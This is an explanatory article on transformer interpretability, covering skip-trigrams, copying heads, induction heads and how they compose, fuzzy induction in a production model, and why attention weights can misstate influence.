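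Together, a head's two tables describe three-token patterns. The score table shows which destination tokens attend to a given source token, and the OV table shows which next tokens that source promotes when attended to. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams and write them as source … destination, output. Any number of tokens can come between the source and the destination, but the output comes directly after the destination.

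Researchers looked for skip-trigrams by searching the tables for large entries. In one head, the destinations that attend most strongly to the source "perfect" include "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". According to *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on the work, the head then mostly promotes "perfect" itself and, less strongly, "super", "absolute" and "pure". Once "perfect" has appeared in a text, the head makes the model more likely to use it again, but only after words that could plausibly come before it.

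Much of what the heads learned was this kind of copying, and some of it reflects how the model splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in such cases. At "R", they attend back to an earlier single token " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely to come next.

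Other skip-trigrams record facts. When the source is "Israel" and the destination is "K", one head promotes "nes", forming the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

Searching for large entries can be misleading when the entries are scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between one destination's scores. Adding 10 to every score for "are" would not change its attention pattern. A score of 12 for one destination can therefore mean less attention than a score of 3 for another. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly correct way to put the scores of different destinations on a common scale.

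### Why "keep … in mind" also promotes "in bay"

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables, neither of which contains all three tokens. If a is the source, b the destination and c the output, the head's contribution has the form

f(a, b) × g(a, c),

where f is the attention weight and g, the entry in the OV table, does not depend on the destination.

Suppose a head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The destination "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.8, "at" gives it 0.6, and the OV table adds 5 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds these amounts:

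| Destination | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 4 | 4 |
| "at" | 3 | 3 |

The wanted entries are the 4 in the upper left and the 3 in the lower right, but the other two come with them. For any f and g, the product of the two wanted entries equals the product of the two unwanted ones (here 4 × 3 = 4 × 3), so if the wanted entries are positive, the unwanted ones cannot be zero. Because attention weights are never negative, the unwanted entries must also be positive. The head therefore has to promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well.

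Two heads could solve the problem if one read "keep" from "in" and promoted "mind" while the other read it from "at" and promoted "bay", but 12 heads have to handle a very large number of phrases. The direct path can also help by lowering "bay" after "in" by 4 and "mind" after "at" by 3, which cancels the unwanted entries. This lowers both pairs even in texts without "keep", but does little harm if the pairs rarely occur.

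An error in a head's tables therefore doesn't always cause an error in the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues saw many such errors in the tables but did not measure how much they hurt the predictions, and they suspected that sharing one head between phrases did more good than harm overall. They valued the finding mainly as an early case of using a model's weights to explain a failure that would look baffling from its outputs alone.

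Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, describe what the factored form can express. They prove that a single layer of linear attention, which has no softmax, can represent any function of the form Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) w(x_j), provided the embedding has as many dimensions as there are tokens. The effect w depends only on the source, as in the example above. They also propose HyperAttention, a layer that can capture interactions between three or more tokens at once.

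### Competition between skip-trigrams

Softmax makes one-layer models more expressive than a list of skip-trigrams. Suppose a model reads two words and a question mark, then has to predict "yes" or "no". The answer is "yes" after "sun up ?" and "moon down ?", and "no" after "sun down ?" and "moon up ?".

If every earlier word adds a fixed amount to the score of "yes" relative to "no", the model cannot learn this. Call the amounts s(sun), s(moon), s(up) and s(down), and let s(?) cover everything that comes from the question mark. The two "yes" cases require

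s(sun) + s(up) + s(?) > 0 and s(moon) + s(down) + s(?) > 0.

The two "no" cases require

s(sun) + s(down) + s(?) < 0 and s(moon) + s(up) + s(?) < 0.

Adding the first pair shows that the sum of all four words plus 2 s(?) is positive, but adding the second pair shows that it is negative.

Yet two attention heads are enough. From the question mark, the first head gives "moon" a very high score, "up" and "down" middling scores, and "sun" and the question mark very low ones. If "moon" is present, it takes almost all of the weight, and because its column in the OV table is empty, the head writes almost nothing. If "sun" is present, the head attends to the second word and promotes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head writes almost nothing when "sun" is present, and otherwise promotes "no" for "up" and "yes" for "down".

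Both heads have ordinary tables, and every entry is correct. But the entry that links "up" to "yes" has no effect in a text that contains "moon", and a reader can discover this only by comparing it with other entries and knowing which words occur together. Elhage and colleagues note in passing that an attention weight depends on all possible sources, but their skip-trigrams leave this out. The discussion around *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* includes a stronger warning that thinking of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams can hide the algorithm they use.

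### Testing a head for copying

Because so many heads copied, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without having to read the tables. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if M only rescales it, so that Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. In an expanded OV table, v represents a combination of tokens, such as plural words, or one word with and without a capital letter. If λ is positive, a head that reads this combination raises the logits of the same combination.

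A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. A copying head's matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied significantly, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

The test takes little compute because the table has a low rank. Moving the first factors of a matrix product to the end does not change its non-zero eigenvalues, so we can find those of W_U W_O W_V W_E, a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix, from W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64.

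Elhage and colleagues regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

| | Reading token 1 | Reading token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to logit 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Added to logit 2 | −2 | 5 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, both positive, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so reading token 1 lowers the score of token 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 5 = 4, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens promote themselves on average. The researchers also considered using the diagonal itself, or counting how often a token promotes itself more than any other. These measures gave similar results, but it remained unclear what should count as copying. In somewhat larger models, for instance, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the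 words themselves.

Language models can now find copying heads from weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the four middle blocks of three small character-level models, without their embeddings and unembeddings, and a Python session to analyse them with. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the copying head that Kundu had identified by measurement. Claude also said every time that the training text was English, but only one model had been trained on English. The other two had been trained on Python code and Japanese in Latin letters. In the earlier study that Kundu was trying to replicate, GPT-6 Astra had listed exactly the right copying heads for all three models studied.

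### Understanding a table with billions of entries

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has 2.5 billion entries. A model with twelve heads has 25 tables, two for each head and one for the direct path, which together hold more than 60 billion entries. If the stream has 768 dimensions, the model has about 79 million weights, so the expanded tables have roughly 800 times as many entries as the model has weights.

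Elhage and colleagues claim to understand the model only in the way one can understand a giant linear regression or a large database. Every number has a stated meaning and no unknown algorithm remains, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. The comparison to regression fits very well when the attention patterns are frozen, because the model is then linear in its tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model also shares a familiar weakness of regressions, which is that one weight can stand in for another when inputs are correlated. For example, a head may have an entry of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already supplies it.

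The claim is too strong for the model as it actually runs. The sun-and-moon example shows that competition for attention can change what an entry does, which doesn't happen in a regression on skip-trigrams.

Later work also casts doubt on looking for the largest entries. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer model with an MLP layer, turning 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest entry for "IN" in the direct path promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this entry affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

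Such entries arise because 4,096 tokens have to share a stream of 256 dimensions. The model cannot set each entry of the table separately, so some entries are side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call them interference weights. The direct path involves no attention and no MLP layer, so neither can explain this entry. In the full prediction, each of the three routes to the logits gave its highest score to a different token: " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. But all three gave "E" a fairly high score, so it had the highest total.

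Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the entries by how much they affected the model's predictions on real text. For "IN", this moved "utions" far down the list and "E" to second place. Removing the 70% of entries with the least effect raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.4. But about half the entries in a random sample helped a little on average, so even this tiny model has tens of millions of useful entries. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparser description would need units other than tokens and the features they used for the MLP layer.

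Interference also shaped research on larger models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt, mainly to avoid interference.

### Why MLP layers block the expansion

Path expansion works because every step between the tokens and the logits is linear once the attention patterns are fixed. An MLP layer adds a step that is not linear, usually a smooth relative of ReLU called GeLU. Suppose the direct path contributes −2 to a neuron's input and one head contributes 3. With a ReLU, the neuron outputs 1. The direct path alone would produce 0, and the head alone would produce 3. These don't add up to 1, so we cannot split the output into one term per path.

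In a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer, the difficulty lies in the neurons, but the expansion still works on either side of them. Each neuron's input is a sum over the direct path and the heads, and its output affects the logits linearly through the MLP's output matrix and W_U.

We could repeat the freezing trick with the matrix D from the previous section, which marks the active ReLU neurons. The logits would again be linear, but we would have much more left to explain. An attention score in the first layer depends on two tokens and their positions, but whether a neuron is active depends on the sum of what the direct path and all the heads contribute, and there are thousands of neurons at every position.

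Elhage and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to study MLP neurons one by one, as they had in InceptionV1, but found most of these neurons much harder to interpret than attention heads. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads read from or write to them, so researchers can understand less than a third of a model without understanding its MLP layers.

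*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write down separate paths despite the non-linear layers. It replaces each non-linear function with a polynomial, much like a Taylor series, and collects everything the polynomials miss in a remainder. The sum is exact only with the remainder included, and the remainder does not generally vanish as the degree of the polynomials increases.

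Chen and colleagues used the method to read skip-trigrams from the first attention layer of OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, leaving out position and all paths through MLP layers. One head promoted "purposes" after "for … use", and others handled dates or mathematical text. When they removed four of these heads in turn, the logits fell each time, by 0.157 for the mathematics head but only 0.0001 for a head associated with "into account". They suggest that other components can produce the same predictions, and that the paths they left out also matter.

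## Induction heads: two heads working in sequence

If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again, "Sally" is a good guess for the next token. A one-layer model can make this guess only if its tables already link the two words, because its heads can't select a token to copy based on the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers learn a rule that works for any tokens A and B. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and call it induction.

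It takes two heads to predict that a second A will be followed by B, as the first was. A previous-token head in the first layer copies A's identity to B's position, so the residual stream there records that B came after A. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and copies B into the prediction.

### Induction on a random sequence

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. This is a hard test because nothing the model has learned about ordinary text helps it predict the order of random tokens. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

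We can follow the two heads through a short sequence of this kind: a start token, then "lamp", "seven", "Oslo", "lamp", "seven", "Oslo". The stream has six entries at each position. The first three identify the current token, with (1, 0, 0) for "lamp", (0, 1, 0) for "seven", (0, 0, 1) for "Oslo" and zeros for the start token. The last three are zero until a perfect previous-token head fills them with the previous token's identity. Position 3 then holds (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which means "seven, preceded by lamp".

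The induction head's query is 8 times the first three entries at the destination, and its key is the last three entries at the source. At position 5, the second "lamp", the query is (8, 0, 0). The key at position 3 is (1, 0, 0), so position 3 scores 8, while positions 2, 4 and 5 score 0. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start token when they find no match, so we give the start token a score of 4 for every query. Position 3 then gets a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴ + 3), or 0.981.

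The head's value is the first three entries at the source, which encode "seven" at position 3. The head therefore raises the logit of "seven", which is the correct next token.

| Position | Token | Recorded as the token before | Position with most weight | Weight | Token promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | lamp | none | 1 | 0.982 | almost none |
| 3 | seven | lamp | 1 | 0.965 | almost none |
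| 4 | Oslo | seven | 1 | 0.948 | almost none |
| 5 | lamp | Oslo | 3 | 0.981 | seven |
| 6 | seven | lamp | 4 | 0.981 | Oslo |
| 7 | Oslo | seven | 5 | 0.980 | lamp |

The source token's identity does not affect the attention score. If position 3 held "eight" instead of "seven", the head would attend to it just as strongly from position 5 and promote "eight".

### Query-, key- and value-composition

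A later head composes with an earlier one when it uses what the earlier head wrote. A head reads the stream through three matrices, so there are three kinds of composition. In key-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys, as in our example. In query-composition it changes the queries, and in value-composition it changes the values.

Induction can also use query-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, rather than its identity. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and uses the result as its query, so it attends to B. This works only if the model keeps position vectors in the residual stream, which models with rotary encoding do not.

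To see how composition enters the attention scores, we can expand them as we expanded the logits of the one-layer model. A second-layer head reads the embedding plus the outputs of the first-layer heads. With 12 such heads, both the destination's vector and the source's vector are sums of 13 terms, so the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j splits into 169 products. One product involves no composition, 12 involve only query-composition, 12 only key-composition and 144 both. If the previous-token head reads only from the position before, the product behind induction is

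t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1}.

Like the score tables of the one-layer model, the matrix in parentheses has one entry for every pair of tokens. Those tables compare the destination token with the source token, but this matrix compares the destination token with the token before the source. An induction head needs high scores where these two tokens are the same.

Elhage and colleagues checked this with the eigenvalue test they had used for copying. In an induction head, both this table and the expanded OV table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads they had found were at the extreme positive end for both tables. They had first noticed these heads for their strong key-composition, so they considered whether the check was circular. But strong composition only makes the table's entries large, and it gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

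### Virtual heads

Value-composition differs from the other two kinds because the two heads merge into one. If head h₂ moves what head h₁ has already moved, the result at position i is

Σ_k (A^h2 A^h1)_ik (W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1) x_k.

This has the same form as the output of a single head with attention pattern A^h2 A^h1 and OV matrix W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two perfect previous-token heads form a virtual head that reads from two positions back. Queries and keys don't combine like this, because they change where a head reads, and their effect passes through the softmax.

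Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual ones. The number of virtual heads made from two heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that large models might use virtual heads for small jobs, such as passing on the tense of a text, that need far fewer dimensions than a whole head provides.

They then tested whether virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model. First they ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern. In a second run, they forced the heads to use these patterns and saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path from embedding to logits. In a third run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. Because the heads had computed those outputs from the embeddings alone, this run included every individual head but no virtual ones. The difference in loss between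 the third run and the full model, which measures what the virtual heads contribute, was small. The individual heads in the second layer mattered most.

This result is not evidence against induction heads, because the test removed only value-composition. The saved patterns came from the normal run, so they already included all the effects of query- and key-composition.

### Measuring composition from the weights

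Elhage and colleagues also wanted to find composing heads without running the model. For key-composition, they computed

‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖),

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The ratio is zero if the later head's keys ignore everything the earlier head writes. For query-composition they replaced W_QK^h2 with its transpose, and for value-composition with W_OV^h2. They also subtracted the average result for random matrices of the same shape, because these overlap a little by chance.

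In our example, ignoring the start token's extra score, W_QK has three entries of 8, the previous-token head's W_OV has three entries of 1, and their product has three entries of 8. The key-composition is therefore 13.9 / (13.9 × 1.73), or 0.58. Query- and value-composition are zero because the induction head computes its queries and values from the first three entries of the stream, and the previous-token head writes only to the last three.

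Elhage and colleagues at first reported only one kind of significant composition in the two-layer model, between the keys of several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. Most other heads appeared to work alone, much like heads in a one-layer model.

They later found that a software error had hidden some of the composition in this figure. To save time, their code had reordered matrix products in the same way as for the eigenvalue test, but this shortcut can change the norm. For instance, multiplying the matrices

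(1 0; 0 0) and (0 1; 0 0)

gives a norm of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The code had in effect measured whether the induction head builds its query from the same information that the previous-token head moves. Induction heads do exactly this, so they stood out, while other kinds of composition nearly vanished. The corrected figure still shows strong key-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error affected no other figure.

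Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, criticise the corrected measure too, because a few directions with large weights can dominate it. Suppose a later head reads two perpendicular directions, with weights of 10 and 1. An earlier head writes with equal strength to one of these and to a third direction that the later head ignores. The heads share one direction in either case, but the ratio is 0.70 if that direction has weight 10 and 0.07 if it has weight 1.

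Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and compares only the subspaces that two heads write to and read from. It finds the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles:

PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ_m.

Here m is the number of dimensions in each subspace, which for a head is the length of its keys and values. The result ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to m for identical ones. It is 1 in both versions of the example above. In our induction circuit, it reaches its maximum of 3 between the previous-token head's output and the induction head's keys.

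In a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues paired each of two previous-token heads with the strongest induction head. The projection kernel was high for both pairs and low for all others, while the older ratio was high for only one of the two and noisier across the other pairs. In GPT-2 small, they used both measures to search for heads with known roles, mostly in a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the older ratio 0.265. For value-composition, however, three other similarity measures did better than either of these.

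The projection kernel ignores the size of weights, which can matter. A head that reads a direction with a weight of 10 responds more to what another head writes there than a head with a smaller weight does. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they warn that their method may not carry over directly to grouped-query attention.

### What the attention patterns leave out

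In InceptionV1, a single grid of weights between two curve detectors shows how the later one assembles a long curve from short pieces. The weights of two attention heads can show that they work together, but no such grid describes induction, because the positions the heads connect depend on the text. In our example, the identity of "lamp" moves from position 2 to position 3, where it causes the induction head at position 5 to read "seven". If the first "lamp, seven" had come 500 tokens earlier, the same two heads could still have found it. A pair of convolutional layers could do so only if their windows reached that far.

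Neither head's attention pattern alone shows this algorithm. The previous-token head has much the same pattern on every text. The induction head's pattern shows that the second "lamp" attends to "seven", but not that the word before "seven" is the reason. If we replace the first "lamp" with a word that appears nowhere else, the weight on position 3 falls from 0.981 to 0.017, even though the token at position 3 is still "seven".

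Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, can also miss this dependence, as Elhage and colleagues point out. At a weight of 0.981, softmax is almost flat, so lowering the score by 0.1 lowers the weight by only about 0.002. These methods may therefore attribute little of the prediction to the first "lamp", even though the prediction depends on it entirely.

A previous-token head can also look useless if we measure only what it adds to the logits directly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small transformer that had learned to look up labels in its context with 99.99% accuracy. When the researchers cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. Those heads could still influence the prediction through the second layer.

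### The sudden change during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later ones. They studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers (some without MLP layers) and larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

Because MLP layers make weights hard to read, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and raise that token's logit. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

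In every model with more than one layer, this difference grew suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump, but none of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

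The predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To go beyond coincidence in time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

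k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1},

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A single head can then match on the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models with this change did go through the sudden improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. In small models without MLP layers, the researchers also removed heads one at a time and found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

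Olsson and colleagues had weaker evidence that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models, and they rated it as medium and correlational. They had no such removal experiments for their larger models and only about 15 snapshots of each during training. They also pointed out that the sudden change could be the moment when models learn to compose layers in general. Induction heads would then be only one of several mechanisms that appear together, and larger models have room for more of the others.

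### What later work changed

Later experiments separated two abilities that the term "in-context learning" had covered. One is predicting later tokens in a prompt better than earlier ones, which Olsson and colleagues measured as falling loss. The other is few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt.

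*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output carries information about the task. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then replace the head's output with this average when the model processes a prompt with shuffled example answers. The head scores highly if this makes the correct answer more likely.

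Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads scored fairly highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. The overlap may explain why Crosbie and Shutova found that removing the strongest induction heads significantly harms in-context learning. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites their result as support for the original hypothesis.

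By contrast, the difference in loss between early and late tokens depended more on induction heads in the larger models among the 12. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. Two of them, one that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers in a loop, relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

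Induction heads might still be a necessary step in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while no heads changed in the other direction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. The loss excluded every token that the model could have predicted by induction, about 32% of the training data. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model whose loss excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%.

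Despite this, the model learned to solve few-shot tasks with answers it couldn't copy. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers also made sure that no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. It never went through the sudden change. The ordinary model didn't show one either when Şahin and colleagues measured the difference in loss only on tokens that induction could not predict, so the original measure had mostly captured copying.

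The main results come from one training run per condition, and the model still had some weak induction heads. Even so, they make it unlikely that few-shot learning needs the sudden formation of strong induction heads. They don't contradict the two-head mechanism itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes induction as a previous-token head followed by an induction head, and adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

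### Fuzzy induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Olsson and colleagues had already found that some induction heads in their largest model did more than repeat tokens. One matched words between English, French and German. That head scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, and they suspected that later layers processed its output further.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They found that those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some heads match a word with its antonym, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

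One of these heads is active in poetry. In a poem where an earlier line ends in "dream", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" has not appeared before, so a literal induction head would find no match.

To explain the match, Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features and split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. The pair that contributed most consisted of a feature for a line ending in this vowel sound and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The second feature works like the record "preceded by lamp" in our example, except that it records the preceding sound instead of the preceding token.

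When they split the head's output in the same way, the strongest pair linked a line-break feature at the source to a feature that promotes a line break as the next token. The head therefore matches loosely through its QK circuit but copies literally through its OV circuit. This need not hold for every fuzzy head, since a translation head has to promote a different word from the one it reads.

An attention pattern can be misleading when an earlier head has changed the keys. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head in the same model attends strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head appears to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with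 it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

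## Heads that attend to the first token: attention weight is not influence

In the text about Zambia, one head seemed to attend to the word "a" because an earlier head had written something there. Attention patterns more often mislead because many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, or on a separator or punctuation mark, and move almost nothing from it. Using attention weight to measure influence would therefore overstate how much these tokens affect what the model does.

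### Why a head needs a resting place

Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so a head has to attend to some token even when the text contains nothing relevant to its function.

The induction head in the previous section had this problem at position 4, where "Oslo" appeared for the first time. If the start token had scored 0 like the other sources, each of the four positions would have received a weight of 0.25, and the head would have promoted "lamp", "seven" and "Oslo" by 0.25 each for no good reason. Because the start token had a score of 4 and an empty value, the head promoted them by only 0.017 each.

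Elhage and colleagues describe such tokens as a default or resting position with a small value vector. The first position in a decoder-only model suits this role because every later position can attend to it, and its vector doesn't depend on the text that follows, since the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. If all texts begin with the same start token, training can give that token a key that attracts attention weight by default and a value vector close to zero.

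A small weight on another token can then matter more than the large weight on the first one. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to "Paris":

| Source | Weight | Vector after W_OV | Vector moved | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| "Paris" | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) | 0.30 |

"Paris" contributes more than three times as much as the first token. If its weight rose to 0.2, the first token would still stand out most in a plot of the attention pattern, but the head would move twice as much from "Paris".

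### Separators in BERT

Researchers first studied this pattern closely in BERT, a 2018 transformer that has no causal mask and learns by filling in hidden words. Its input has a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the model on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia and recorded the attention patterns of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. Most segments had 128 tokens, including two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

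Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a way for a head to do nothing. In one head, for example, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb, and the head finds the right verb 86.8% of the time. In the same head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Another possible explanation was that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. In that case, attention from separators should be spread broadly across the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the separators themselves.

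They also measured how the model's loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the loss barely responded to those weights. This test avoids the problem of flat softmax from the previous section, because it changes the weights directly rather than the scores. If L is the loss and h_i the head's output at the destination, the response is

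∂L/∂A_ij = (∂L/∂h_i) · (W_OV x_j).

It can be small because the vector W_OV x_j is short, or because later layers ignore the direction in which it points.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured each source's contribution as the length of A_ij W_OV x_j, including the model's bias terms. Separators contributed little to BERT's heads despite their large weights, because their transformed vectors were short. The weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two tended to cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

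Among ordinary words, BERT also moved shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, a difference that the average attention weights did not show. Kobayashi and colleagues also examined a German–English translation model, where attention weights had given noisy matches between source words and their translations. Using vector lengths instead gave more accurate matches.

Elhage and colleagues display value-weighted patterns for the same reason, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector. Their version leaves out W_O, which can change the length of the vector the head writes.

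The length of a weighted vector still doesn't measure its influence. If a head puts equal weight on two sources whose transformed vectors are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), both lengths are large, but the head writes nothing because the vectors cancel. A long vector can also point in a direction that no later layer reads. Value-weighting therefore fixes one error in measuring what a head moves, but it doesn't show what the rest of the model does with it.

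### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers had already disputed the broader question of whether attention weights explain a prediction. The dispute mostly concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and pass a summary along. In the usual model, one such network read forwards and another read backwards, and together they produced a vector h_t for every word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors with weights α_t, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

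In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles and medical notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the word's input, and how much the prediction changes when the word is left out.

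On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the first measure was only 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. The other two measures usually agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately, the correlation with attention rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

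They then kept every h_t fixed and changed only the weights. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the typical change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the predictions were practically identical. Shuffling that review's weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. The medical notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

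Some simple algebra shows why such alternatives are easy to find. In a yes-or-no classifier, the prediction depends on

θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t (θ · h_t),

where θ holds the weights of the final layer. The attention weights therefore only average one number per word. If two words have the same number, the model can move all its weight from one to the other without changing the prediction. An average film review in the data had 179 words, which leaves a lot of freedom. Recurrent networks add to it because they can carry information about "waste" into the vectors of other words.

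Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other importance measures but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, without showing that any one model would produce them. In a real model, the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the model and has to work for all texts.

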